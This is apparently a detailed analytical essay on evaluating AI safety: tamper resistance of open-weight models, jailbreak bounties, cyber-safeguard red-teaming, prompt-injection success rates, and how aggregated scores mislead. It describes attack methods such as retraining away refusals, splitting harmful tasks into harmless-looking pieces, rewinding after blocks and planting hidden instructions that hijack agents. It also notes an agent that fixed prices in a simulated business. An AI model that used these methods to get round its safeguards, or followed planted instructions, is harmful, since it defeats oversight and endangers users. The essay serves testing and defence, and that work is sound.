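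OpenAI didn't repeat the worst-case study for these models, reasoning that the earlier findings still applied because the new training included no additional biological or cybersecurity data. This is a fair argument about dangerous capability, since an attacker could already retrain gpt-oss and nothing in the new training would obviously give a better starting point for making weapons. The argument wouldn't have worked for refusals, as the table shows, so OpenAI was right to measure those again.

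### How well protections survive retraining

Early estimates put the cost of removing refusals very low. Toh and Jain cite work that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model, for less than $200. For a popular model, only the first attacker has to pay this, and many attackers can now use a version that someone else has already modified. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards.

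Testers still need to measure that cost to compare defences and to judge new models before such copies appear. *TamperBench* does this with nine attacks, most of which retrain the model. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They scored harm from 0 to 1 based on compliance and quality, as Murphy and colleagues did.

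The limit on lost knowledge prevents a misleading result. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. It complied with every request but had lost much of the knowledge that would make its help dangerous.

Even with the limit, all 21 models reached harm scores above 0.74. The strongest attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which also worked through commercial fine-tuning services. Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93.

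Defences have made limited progress. One called TAR cut the worst-case harm score of Llama-3-8B by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test from 45% to about 18%. Some of that drop came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, Booster, lowered the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

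Weak test attacks probably explain some of the field's more optimistic claims. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defence held for only several hundred when outsiders attacked it. A report of tamper resistance should therefore state how many steps the attack ran, what data it used and how many settings the testers tried. A defence like Booster may still protect honest users from accidentally weakening a model.

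Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training data looks more promising, because an attacker can't recover that knowledge by removing refusals. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes the Deep Ignorance project, which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data without material relevant to biological weapons. The models scored near chance on tests of that knowledge and kept their general abilities. Further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material didn't raise them to the level of unfiltered models.

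That is far more resistance than the defences in TamperBench showed, but the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology-related data in several of the datasets for gpt-oss, and found no clear effect when it compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. Filtering may also work less well on specialised models. Scale, an AI data company, studied models that learn from biological data, such as Evo 2, with universities and safety groups. The models' developers had removed data on dangerous pathogens, but the researchers found that harmful knowledge could persist in the models' inner layers and that common techniques could recover it.

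Filtering also can't stop an attacker from giving the model the missing knowledge later. Much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss came from giving it a browser. A developer that relies on filtering should test the model both with and without search tools and relevant documents.

### Fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies

Most people who use an open model probably aren't attackers, but many use a copy that someone has changed, for example by fine-tuning it on their own data, merging its weights with those of a related model, or compressing it to run on a cheaper machine. As with models tuned through an API, the developer's original results don't describe these copies.

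In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared public fine-tunes with the original models on 15 benchmarks, using a vote of three judge models to assess the answers. The table gives the change in points for four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B, with a minus sign where the fine-tune did worse than the original.

| Copy | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
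|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Fine-tuning can make a model less resistant to harmful requests, even though the average change is less than one point. Individual copies range from 13.5 points worse to 18.5 points better. A copy's name is also a poor guide to how its resistance changed. A coding model lost far more resistance than one whose name refers to harmful training data. The copy that became safest also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

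Eight copies of Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 4.9 points of resistance, but Han and Takahashi count the original Llama model, from before its chat training, as one of the eight. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. These are very small models, and the researchers selected well-documented copies by hand, so the averages don't estimate how much resistance a typical downloaded copy would lose. The spread among copies is better evidence, and wide enough that a company should test the exact copy it intends to use.

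Merges and compressed copies need the same treatment. Merging two models that both refuse a request can produce one that doesn't, because merging combines their weights, not their answers. Compression rounds the weights, which can change the words a model chooses when the probabilities are close. A developer can reduce the compression problem by testing the compressed version. OpenAI did its later training of gpt-oss with most of the weights already stored at about 4 bits each, so people who download that format get a version OpenAI prepared for it. This no longer applies if a third party compresses the model again.

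### What the model cards leave out

The people who make these copies depend on the original model's card for safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all the models had a card. Of these cards, 376 had safety-specific fields, and only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy. A model's popularity did not predict how much safety information its card contained.

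These figures may overstate coverage, because the researchers searched for keywords. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card could be among the 256 counted in this category only because it mentions a model's coding capabilities.

The paper also argues that common open-source licences undermine usage policies. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, grants such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may not be binding. This matters for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released under Apache 2.0 together with its own usage policy. Even a binding policy would be hard to enforce against someone running the model privately.

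As a remedy, Chae and colleagues propose a revised licence, standard usage policies and a safety card. The card asks for:

- the model's version, tools and intended uses, and whether anyone will control access to it;
- the models that shaped it, including any whose answers or feedback it learned from;
- the methods and feedback behind its safety training;
- its responses to direct, reworded, role-play and multi-turn harmful requests, with the size and date of the test;
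- the effort needed to bypass its safeguards, and the method that worked best;
- known failures and areas that nobody has tested;
- a notice that the results apply only to this release, with links to the licence and usage policy.

The entries on ancestry and bypass effort are the most useful additions because a company can't tell from a refusal rate whether a model learned its refusals from another developer's chatbot, or whether someone can remove them in an afternoon. The final notice also instructs anyone who changes the model to retest it and update or replace the card.

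But the proposal requires too little measurement. It makes safety benchmarks optional on the grounds that knowing where a model came from matters more, and some of its entries are only checkboxes, such as whether the model resists role-play jailbreaks. It has no field for dangerous capability after refusals are removed, or for a comparison with existing models. The card should include both results, because a developer could otherwise complete it without doing any of the work OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

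Developers might also fill in the safety card too favourably. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform. Those would help with reputable developers, but the makers of uncensored copies have little reason to complete a card at all, so a missing card should count as a warning.

### What open release offers testers

Testers can produce much better evidence when a model's weights are open. A downloaded file doesn't change, and a tester can publish a digital fingerprint of it so that others can confirm they have the same one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been retired, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the 2025 prefill tests on it through its API. By contrast, TamperBench found TAR's large loss of knowledge by using weights that TAR's inventors had published for download.

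Outsiders can also test these models without permission or a time limit. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 test versions for eight days and needed OpenAI to switch off the filters, while anyone can spend a year on gpt-oss. FAR.AI's prefill study of 50 models was feasible only because the researchers could control the start of every answer.

Access to a model's weights also lets people repair it. Han and Takahashi derived a small weight change from an aligned Llama model and added it to the fine-tuned copies, which raised their resistance to harmful requests by about 8.5 points on average. A company could use this patch to make its own chatbot safer, although an attacker with the weights could remove it. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, but they credit open release with allowing private local use, improving support for neglected languages and reducing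 dependence on a few large companies.

This openness can make open models look worse than closed ones in the published record. Researchers can attack gpt-oss with every method they know, while a closed model may have fewer reported failures because outsiders had fewer ways to test it. The open model's failures are still a safety concern, since attackers can use the same methods. This is a reason to give outside testers the weights before release, while the developer can still fix what they find.

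## Testing filtered products, agents and vetted access

Someone who downloads a model can run it without any filters. On a developer-hosted service, filters can determine most of what a user receives, and the developer can set them differently for different customers. Several systems can therefore use the same weights, and each system needs its own test.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, share their weights but not all their classifiers. Fable 5 also handles requests that a classifier flags differently in the apps and on the API. In the apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the request, and the app tells the user about the switch. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, although customers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

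Any result obtained with filters on needs a date, because filters can change while the weights stay the same. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it because the company had changed how Fable 5 handles requests for help building frontier AI models. Flagged requests of that kind now go to an Opus model.

### Which version each part of the card describes

Anthropic tested different configurations for different purposes. "Helpful-only" in the table means a version of the model with little or no training to refuse.

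| Part of the card | Configuration tested | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trials on biological and chemical weapons | Earlier helpful-only version | Measure knowledge that refusals might hide |
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5 on the API, safeguards off | Measure the model itself and what vetted users get |
| Resistance of the cyber safeguards | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | See whether the public could get round them |
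| Harmful requests | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the API, and Fable 5 with the claude.ai system prompt | Cover the ways people reach Claude |
| Malicious use of coding and computer agents | Mythos 5 | Keep the filters' effects out of the results |
| Alignment | Mostly Mythos 5, under various system prompts | Study the model, not the products |

Testing for cyber risk requires running the model with its safeguards off, to measure how much harm it could do if the filters failed, and with them on, to measure how hard it is to make the filters fail.

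The agent and alignment tests leave a gap because they focus on the model rather than the public product. Testing agents on Mythos 5 makes sense for someone studying the model, but the public uses Fable 5, which has filters and a fallback to Opus 4.8. The alignment chapter also covers the model "rather than specific product surfaces such as the Claude app", and Anthropic says that differences caused by changes to the apps or external safeguards are "not our focus here".

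### Whether the cyber filters notice an attack

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

Anthropic tested these safeguards on ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes (five attempts at each flaw under each of two conditions). Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of 16 stages in the better condition, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8.

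Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but reports no capability scores for Fable 5. The conclusion is plausible, but the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an episode, and the stronger model had done some work by then. A score for Fable 5 with the fallback running would have shown whether that work helped. The purpose of the episodes was also undisguised, so the 407 flags show that the filters can detect open exploit development, but not whether they can detect it when an attacker disguises it.

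### Whether the filters withstand attackers

To test resistance, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If an attacker failed at one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

An automated attacker built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 had up to 400 turns per task. It could split a task into harmless-looking pieces and rewind the conversation after being blocked. It completed 73% of tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5.

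Fable 5 has different weights from Opus 4.8 as well as stricter filters, so the fall from 57% to 5% could come from either. Anthropic had made a copy of Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's for outside testers. Running the automated attacker on that copy could have shown which change was responsible, but Anthropic reports no such run.

Outside testers got mixed results:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
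|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single cyber questions within hours; later, parts of some agentic attacks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
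| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 published jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. This is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to break, but much of it comes from people who had less access than a real attacker would have.

Participants in the bounties could write the system prompt and use other tools, but they had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. To see how much that matters, suppose an attack takes *k* steps and each step gets past the filters with probability *p*. An attacker who has to start again after any block succeeds with probability *p*^*k* per conversation. One who can rewind and try each step up to *r* times succeeds with probability

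(1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*)^*k*.

If an attack has ten steps and each try at a step has a 70% chance of success, an attacker who gets one try per step completes the attack about 3% of the time. An attacker who can rewind after a failure and try each step up to three times completes it about 76% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may close the account after a few blocks, but a test that forbids rewinding can still make long attacks look much harder than they are.

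The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 public attempts took around 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each, so most must have been quick variations. Trajectory Labs, by contrast, got its Firefox exploit by working repeatedly on one strategy with custom software.

The unnamed partner tested the launch safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public, while the UK AI Security Institute developed its own. Their results look contradictory because both sent single requests, but the partner's score of 0% against published jailbreaks evidently didn't predict how the safeguards would do against a new one. The Institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It warns against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods.

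Anthropic expects the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but doesn't claim they are unbreakable. It plans to update them when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Tests before release can't show how well such updates work, so testing that continues after release is a better match for safeguards that keep changing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it will keep running automated attacks during deployment, and will reproduce, fix and retest the jailbreaks people report.

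### What the filters and the app's prompt each contribute

For ordinary harmful conversations, Anthropic reports enough configurations to separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the app's system prompt. The table shows how often responses were harmless or appropriate.

| Test | Mythos 5, API | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all topics | 97.09% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
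| Child safety, long conversations | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations | 54% | 58% | 96% |

In the API tests, which used no system prompt, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differed only in their safeguards. The safeguards made no clear difference, as the 4-point gap on self-harm was well within the 14-point margin of error. Adding the claude.ai system prompt to Fable 5 raised the self-harm figure by 38 points. That prompt was a near-final version, so the results are close to those for the app at launch, but they don't come from the live app.

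On the API, without a system prompt, Fable 5 handled these conversations appropriately only 58% of the time. Its additional classifiers target other subjects, so it isn't surprising that they do little here, but a company might reasonably expect the "safeguarded" version of a model to be safer for distressed users.

The app's prompt doesn't help every model. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, appropriate responses in the long child-safety conversations fell from 92% on the API to 85% with the claude.ai prompt. The margins of error are 3 and 4 points, so the decline is probably real. For Fable 5, the prompt also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%.

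Testers need to grade everything a surface displays, not only the final answer. Anthropic found that summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning in some cases, including a few about child safety, contained sensitive material that the answer had correctly left out. A customer who shows those summaries to users would expose that material.

### Agents that switch models partway through

An agent that uses tools may send hundreds of requests during one task, and on Fable 5 some of them may go to Opus 4.8. For a single harmful request, the chance of a harmful result is

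P(not flagged, and the main model complies) + P(flagged, and the fallback model complies).

If the service blocks flagged requests without a fallback, the second term is zero.

Anthropic sent 61 malicious requests to its coding agent, ten times each. Without additional safeguards, Mythos 5 failed to refuse in 9.75% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 failed to refuse in 4.76%. Fable 5 combines the two models, but its rate need not fall between theirs. It could be zero if the filters catch everything Mythos 5 would help with and Opus 4.8 refuses all of it. It could also be as high as 14.5% if the filters flag only the requests that Opus 4.8 would answer. The second case is very unlikely, but the separate scores don't rule it out, so the combined system has to be tested to find its rate.

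Anthropic ran a small test of models behind their production classifiers as part of its alignment work. An automated investigator tried to get Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 to help with misuse. It ran about 440 investigations per model, far fewer than in the main audit, and could take at most 50 actions in each. Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse than the other two, but more than half of its conversations involved a switch to Opus 4.8, so its score describes the two models together.

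A fallback that reduces misuse may create other risks. In Anthropic's coding tests without extra safeguards, prompt injections succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, far more often than on Mythos 5. An agent that switches to Opus 4.8 halfway through a task may therefore become easier for a third party to hijack.

A report on an agent should state how often the fallback model took over and give separate results for runs with and without a switch to it. Anthropic reports this for one outside test, in which Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business. No request triggered the fallback, so the price-fixing that Andon Labs observed came from the main model.

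The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds sections on what the cyber safeguards cover and how the fallback affects the alignment results. Anthropic also changed the filters to let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, so Fable 5's flag rates no longer apply to that task.

### Access for vetted users

Vetted access often removes some filters but keeps others. In its earlier programme for GPT-5.5, OpenAI relaxed its classifiers for approved defenders but still blocked requests for credential theft and malware deployment.

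The name of a vetted model may not reveal which filters it has. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" when introducing the product, but no safeguards when explaining the tests. Both can be true if the tested version differs slightly from the one customers get. For example, a biologist approved for the life-sciences programme is presumably still subject to the cyber filters. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a code scanner available to every Claude Enterprise customer. Those customers use the less filtered model through a narrow product, so neither the Fable 5.1 results nor the Mythos 5.1 results apply exactly to what they use.

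OpenAI has two tiers of vetted access, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual system-level filters. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training to improve its hacking skills and refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each configuration completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

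| Configuration | Weights | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | General | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | General | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Retrained | 95.0% |

Removing the filters from the same weights added half a percentage point, while switching to the retrained model added 93 points. The model's training caused almost all the refusals on these requests. A company with Daybreak Blue access might have expected "guardrails removed" to have a much larger effect.

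The filters had little to stop because OpenAI chose requests that the general model almost always refuses. They could matter much more after a jailbreak has overcome the model's refusals. Running GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the ordinary filters would show how much they stop when the model complies, but OpenAI gives no such result. It also doesn't state how many requests it used, so the half-point difference may be due to chance.

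OpenAI promised to publish a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber later, so the announcement was the main public evidence at launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of its safety documents, now lists a GPT-6 Cyber System Card for the next generation. A model with different weights should have a separate card. Daybreak Blue changes only the filters, so its results belong in the general model's card, beside the ordinary results.

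According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI blocked exploit creation in the general release of GPT-6 Astra and planned to give Daybreak users more access later. Test results for the public version won't cover what Daybreak users receive.

The amount of reasoning is another setting that can differ between a test and a product. For its August update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest deployed reasoning setting, to represent most use, and capability tests at the highest. Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but a security team running an agent for hours at high effort is using a setting at which OpenAI tested capability but not safety. In a revision to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

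### A comparison of apps with APIs

Developers can turn their own filters on and off, but outsiders usually have to compare public surfaces, which may differ in several ways at once. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran into this problem at McGill University in Canada when they tested four chatbots for *Online Harms AI Audit*.

A language model played the user and had up to 20 turns to steer each conversation from a harmless subject towards one of ten harmful goals, such as encouraging self-harm or inciting violence. The researchers ran every goal three times in English and three times in French, for 60 conversations per system. Another model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied.

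| Provider | Success on the API | Success in the app | Model on the API | Models in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% | None | Not given |

The Claude app figure is calculated from its separate English and French rates.

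ChatGPT's app looks much safer than its API, but Steel and colleagues don't attribute the difference to its filters. The app mostly served a smaller model than the one they tested on the API, and no filter visibly blocked a conversation. The app could still have had a protective system prompt or a filter that worked silently. They also reached the API through OpenRouter, so the gateway may account for some of the gap.

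They chose GPT-5.3-chat because its capability lies between those of the two models in the app, but that doesn't mean its safety does too. Their comparison of two successive Gemini versions shows why. The overall attack success rate hardly changed, from 58% to 62%, but successful attacks on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

Claude provides the cleanest comparison because the API and the app both served Haiku 4.5. Attacks succeeded once on the API and four times in the app. The difference is too small to mean much, but it isn't evidence that the app added protection.

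Meta AI's low rate is also hard to interpret because its filter blocked 87% of conversations, usually at the harmless opening. An app that blocks a whole subject will score well on this test, so testers should include ordinary conversations on the same subjects to measure how often the filter blocks harmless use.

### Separating the filters from the model

To explain ChatGPT's gap, a tester needs to run the app's model on the API. Let *r*(model, surface) be the attack success rate. Then

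*r*(chat, API) − *r*(mini, app) = [*r*(chat, API) − *r*(mini, API)] + [*r*(mini, API) − *r*(mini, app)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of everything the app adds. Steel and colleagues measured roughly the two rates on the left, 62% and 38%. If GPT-5.3-mini scored 40% on the API, changing the model would account for 22 points of the 24-point difference. If it scored 60%, what the app adds would account for 22 points.

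The full design also includes a run of GPT-5.3-chat in the app, because a filter may help one model more than another. OpenAI could do both this run and the first one, but outsiders generally can't choose the app's model that precisely, and they can't do the first run if the API doesn't offer GPT-5.3-mini.

Several precautions would make the comparison more reliable:

- Record which model answers each turn. ChatGPT sometimes began a conversation with GPT-5.5 and then switched to the smaller model, and those conversations need separate results.
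- Repeat some API runs directly with the developer, to check whether the gateway changes anything.
- Alternate between app and API runs over the same days, in case the developer updates one of them.
- Give the attacker the same powers on both surfaces. Steel and colleagues turned off rewinding everywhere, which made the comparison fair but the attack weaker.

The number of conversations has to rise as well. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

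7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent conversations. That comes to 64 for a gap as large as ChatGPT's, close to the 60 in the audit. To detect an effect of 10 points, say between 40% and 50%, each group needs about 385. Repeated attacks on the same goal aren't fully independent, so it would be better to add goals than to repeat the existing ten.

The additional API runs would be cheap. The GPT-5.3-chat conversations cost about $17, so at the same price per conversation, 385 would cost roughly $110, plus the cost of judging them. Testing the app is harder because each conversation has to go through a browser and a logged-in account whose stored memories may affect later answers. A developer can avoid both problems by running the same model in a test copy of the app, with its filters on and then off.

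## What is lost when the results are combined into one score

A developer that tests every surface gets a table of results, but journalists and customers usually want one number. Anthropic's prompt-injection tests show how much the method of combining the results affects that number.

An indirect prompt injection hides an instruction in an email or web page that an agent reads. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. One hidden instruction can hijack many agents, because any agent that reads the instruction may follow it.

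In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts when the model was writing code, 0.82% when it was operating a computer through the screen, and 29.7% when it was browsing the web.

### Four ways to combine three results

| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10.3% | How often do attacks succeed if each surface gets the same number? |
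| Mean weighted 90% coding, 5% computer use, 5% browsing | 1.9% | How often do they succeed if they are spread like the work of a customer who mostly writes code? |
| All attempts pooled | 3.7% | How often did they succeed across Anthropic's own tests? |
| Highest rate | 29.7% | How often can an attacker succeed by choosing the weakest surface? |

The 90/5/5 split is an assumed example. The weighted mean is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 29.7, and browsing accounts for about three quarters of the total even though it makes up only 5% of use. The pooled figure depends on how many attempts the testers made on each surface, so Anthropic could have lowered it just by running more coding tests.

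All four calculations are correct, but the highest result is about 15 times the lowest. The plain mean is the easiest to calculate but probably the least useful, because few customers divide their work equally among the three surfaces and attackers have no reason to divide their attempts equally.

Counting scenarios instead of attempts changes the numbers again. At least one attack succeeded in 8 of 40 coding scenarios, 4 of 14 computer-use scenarios and 71 of 129 browsing scenarios. The unweighted mean of those shares is 34.5%.

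### Different attackers on each surface

Even the plain mean is doubtful, because the three tests used different attackers. For coding, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the 40 scenarios using earlier models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against the new model. For computer use, an automated attacker was optimised directly against the test cases and also had 200 attempts at each. For browsing, the attacks came from professional human testers, with ten attempts per scenario, and Anthropic counted only the hidden instructions that the model saw.

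Browsing may therefore look worse partly because the attacks on it were stronger. In September, Anthropic published a test that shows how large this effect can be. Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker for the same 40 coding scenarios. The table gives that attacker's results against Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without the detectors Anthropic uses to spot hidden instructions.

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
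|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.70% | 9.26% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 86.87% | 56.87% |
| Computer use | 2.50% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 6.04% | 2.64% |

Fable 5.1's unweighted mean rate across the three surfaces is 4.0% with the original coding attacker and 19.9% with the stronger one, although the model hasn't changed. Coding, which had the lowest rate in June, now has by far the highest.

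The ranking of surfaces can also change with the test. Computer use is the strongest surface in the table but the weakest on a separate benchmark run by Gray Swan. That benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tool use, with attacks collected from public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 overall, which combines 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

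Fable 5's rate of 9.70% also contradicts Anthropic's expectation from June, when it stated, having tested Mythos 5, that Fable 5 "inherits these gains". In these coding tests, Fable 5's fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 99% of the requests, so the public product's rate was about 20 times that of Mythos 5 and slightly worse than the 7.03% Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.8 itself.

The comparison between June and September isn't exact, since Anthropic had also reduced the browsing test from 129 scenarios to 110. Newer models are also available. Anthropic announced the next versions in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

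### Rankings that change with the safeguards

Someone choosing between models may care more about how they rank than about their exact rates. In the June browsing test, the ranking depended on whether the safeguards were on.

| Model | Without safeguards | With the safeguards deployed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking on | 31.5% | 0.5% |

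Opus 4.8 goes from last to first. To see why, let *u* be a model's rate without safeguards and *e* the share of successful attacks that the safeguards remove. The rate with safeguards is then

*u*(1 − *e*).

If *e* were the same for every model, the order could never change. Here *e* was about 98% for Opus 4.8, 78% for Mythos 5 and 66% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the models are vulnerable to different kinds of attack, and the safeguards detect some kinds better than others.

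A researcher who wants to know which model has learned to resist hidden instructions needs the rates without safeguards, while a customer needs the rates with safeguards, because those describe the product. An average of the two columns would put Mythos Preview first at about 4%, which is the wrong answer for a customer who could choose Opus 4.8 at 0.5%.

Combining the surfaces adds another problem. This table uses the results with safeguards on all three, and the same assumed weights as before.

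| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing | Plain mean | 90/5/5 mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.41% | 0.46% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.8, thinking on | 2.09% | 5.11% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 5.1% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are almost equal by the plain mean. Mythos 5 is three times as safe by the weighted mean, and Opus 4.8 is slightly safer by the highest rate. None of these summaries shows that Mythos 5 is 13 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in browsing and much less vulnerable everywhere else.

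Mythos Preview has a lower rate than Mythos 5 on every surface, so it ranks ahead under any fixed set of weights, and also when the models are compared by their highest rates. The weights affect the order only when each model has the lower rate on at least one surface.

Averages can also hide the effect of a setting. Without safeguards, turning on extended thinking cut Opus 4.8's coding rate from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised its browsing rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. The plain mean over three surfaces rose only from 13.8% to 15.2%, so a customer who looked only at the mean might think the setting hardly mattered.

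### How a score can improve while every surface gets worse

Weighting by use seems fair, but the weights can change between versions of a model. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Failure rate in chat | Failure rate on the API | Chat's share of use | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1% | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |
| New version | 2% | 12% | 90% | 3.0% |

The new version fails more often on both surfaces, yet its combined score has fallen by almost half because most use has moved to the safer surface. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

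Applying the old shares to the new rates gives 7.0%. The new version therefore made the score 1.5 points worse, and the move towards chat made it 4.0 points better. A comparison of two versions should keep the shares fixed, so that the developer doesn't get credit for changes in how its customers use the model.

The 3.0% is still accurate for a request picked at random, but there can be much more harm even as the score improves. Suppose API use stayed at 500,000 requests and chat grew from 500,000 to 4.5 million. Failures would rise from 55,000 to 150,000, while the combined failure rate would fall from 5.5% to 3.0%.

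### When to use the highest rate and when to weight by use

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can try the app, the API and a downloaded copy, and needs only one to work. If the success rates on these surfaces are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the attacker's success rate is the largest of these. Weighting the rates by use would hide this risk when most customers use a safer surface. The calculation should leave out surfaces the attacker can't reach, such as a vetted programme that would reject their application.

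Prompt injection is less straightforward because the attacker can choose where to plant an instruction but can't choose which surface the victims use. Suppose 10,000 agents each read one hidden instruction, and 90% of them are coding agents, 5% are computer-use agents and 5% are browsing agents. At the June rates for Mythos 5 without safeguards, the attacks would hijack about 41 coding agents, 4 computer-use agents and 149 browsing agents. Browsing is the best target even with only 5% of the use, and it would remain a better target than coding until coding had 66 times as much use as browsing.

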